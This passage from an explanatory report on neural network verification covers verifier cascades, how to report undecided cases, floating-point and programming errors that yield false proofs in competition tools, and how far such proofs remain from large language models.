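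n·T₁ + (n − number certified by the first)·T₂

When T₂ is the same for all inputs, this is faster than running only the second verifier if the first certifies more than a fraction T₁/T₂ of the inputs. For example, if the first verifier takes a tenth as long as the second, it has to certify more than a tenth of the inputs.

The tests used small MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons. In the main example, a fast verifier based on linear programs certified 14% of the images. A slower one based on semidefinite programming, a more precise kind of convex optimisation, certified 22% in 156 minutes. The cascade of both certified 36% in 72 minutes.

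These numbers are surprising, because the more precise verifier should also have certified the easy 14%. But 14 and 22 add up to exactly 36, so the two verifiers had almost no certified images in common. Maleki and colleagues explain that the slower verifier often failed to converge. This would also explain why skipping 14% of the images cut the running time by more than half, since those images must have taken far longer than average. Much of the improvement in this example therefore comes from avoiding a solver's failures, and a more reliable solver would benefit less.

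Running an attack first could save more time. The published algorithm sends every uncertified image through all the verifiers, even if the image isn't robust. Attacks showed that at most 48% of the images could be robust, so the slower verifier could not certify the other 52%. Removing those images first would leave the slower verifier with about 34% of the images instead of 86%. Several of the competition tools already start with an attack.

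### Reporting undecided cases

After the cascade, 36% of the images have proofs, 52% have failed, and 12% remain undecided. Reporting only the 36% counts the undecided images as failures, which is safe for a guarantee but misleading in a comparison. Leaving them out of the total would be worse, because a verifier could then improve the score by leaving difficult images undecided.

For the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, a complete result would be that 60.28% of the 10,000 test images have proofs, 14.33% are undecided, 10.76% have adversarial examples, and the network misclassifies 14.63% before any perturbation. The reader also needs the norm (L-infinity), the verifier and its version, the limit of 1,000 seconds, and the hardware. A faster computer settles more tasks within the same limit, so the certified share can rise even if the network is unchanged.

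Settings matter too, because the competition teams can tune their tools for each benchmark. An average running time is too low if it includes a task stopped at 1,000 seconds, because a full answer would have taken longer, by an unknown amount.

For a region metric, the report should also give the exact constraints on both inputs and the gap between the proven bounds. For the 550-neuron MNIST network, the proven bounds on the safe margin are 23% and 44% of the largest possible margin. If the method has a confidence threshold, readers also need the share of realistic inputs whose confidence exceeds it.

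### Rounding errors and false proofs

A method that is sound in exact arithmetic can still return false proofs when a computer runs it. The verifier may round an upper bound down to below the true value. The deployed network also rounds its calculations, which led a formally verified certifier to issue 24 false certificates for Murray's altered MNIST network.

A verifier can avoid errors in its bounds by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Ten of the 13 competition tools, including PyRAT, ran on computers with graphics processors.

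Rounding can also produce false counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance. For example, the toy network gives label B to every input from −1 to −0.00005. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the input 0.00005, which has label A, would count as a counterexample to this property. Under those rules, one tool could correctly prove the property while another correctly refuted it.

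Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet its constraints exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against another tool's proof. The organisers calculate the output with a fixed version of one program, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could come out differently elsewhere.

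Ordinary programming errors are probably a greater risk. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Their error counts ranged from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, an early version with a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Some tasks have known answers so that such errors can be detected. One benchmark turns 100 logical formulas into networks, much as the proof that verification is NP-complete does, and SuperSimple got 14 of them wrong.

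Where the answers are unknown, false proofs can go unnoticed. SobolBox, another competitor, samples inputs and reports that a property holds if its estimated output range contains no violation. Its developers say this method isn't sound, but it tied for first place on two benchmarks. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark leaves out most images with adversarial examples, so other tools had little chance of exposing a false proof. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its result needs independent confirmation. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

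### The distance to large deployed models

Large language models often have hundreds of billions of parameters, roughly a thousand times as many as VGG16 and millions of times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Proofs over pairs of inputs in a large region are limited to even smaller networks, although they have improved quickly. The earlier confidence-based method handled 15 ReLUs in 2024, and TwoSafe handled 500 in 2026.

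Existing proofs about language cover only parts of a system. In one competition benchmark, a language model turns sentences into vectors of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the vectors. Verifiers check boxes around the vectors of paraphrased sentences. One verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled all 1,080 tasks, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. But the proofs don't cover the language model, so the vector for a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

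*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of the attention in a single layer of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, in about one second per sample. Its tests of the first two layers used five samples each. A result about attention in one layer doesn't establish that the model's answer stays the same.

Sampling has no such size limit, since it only requires running the model. Showing that the failure probability is below 1% takes 300 runs, or five minutes at one second per run. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million runs, or 35 days on one machine.
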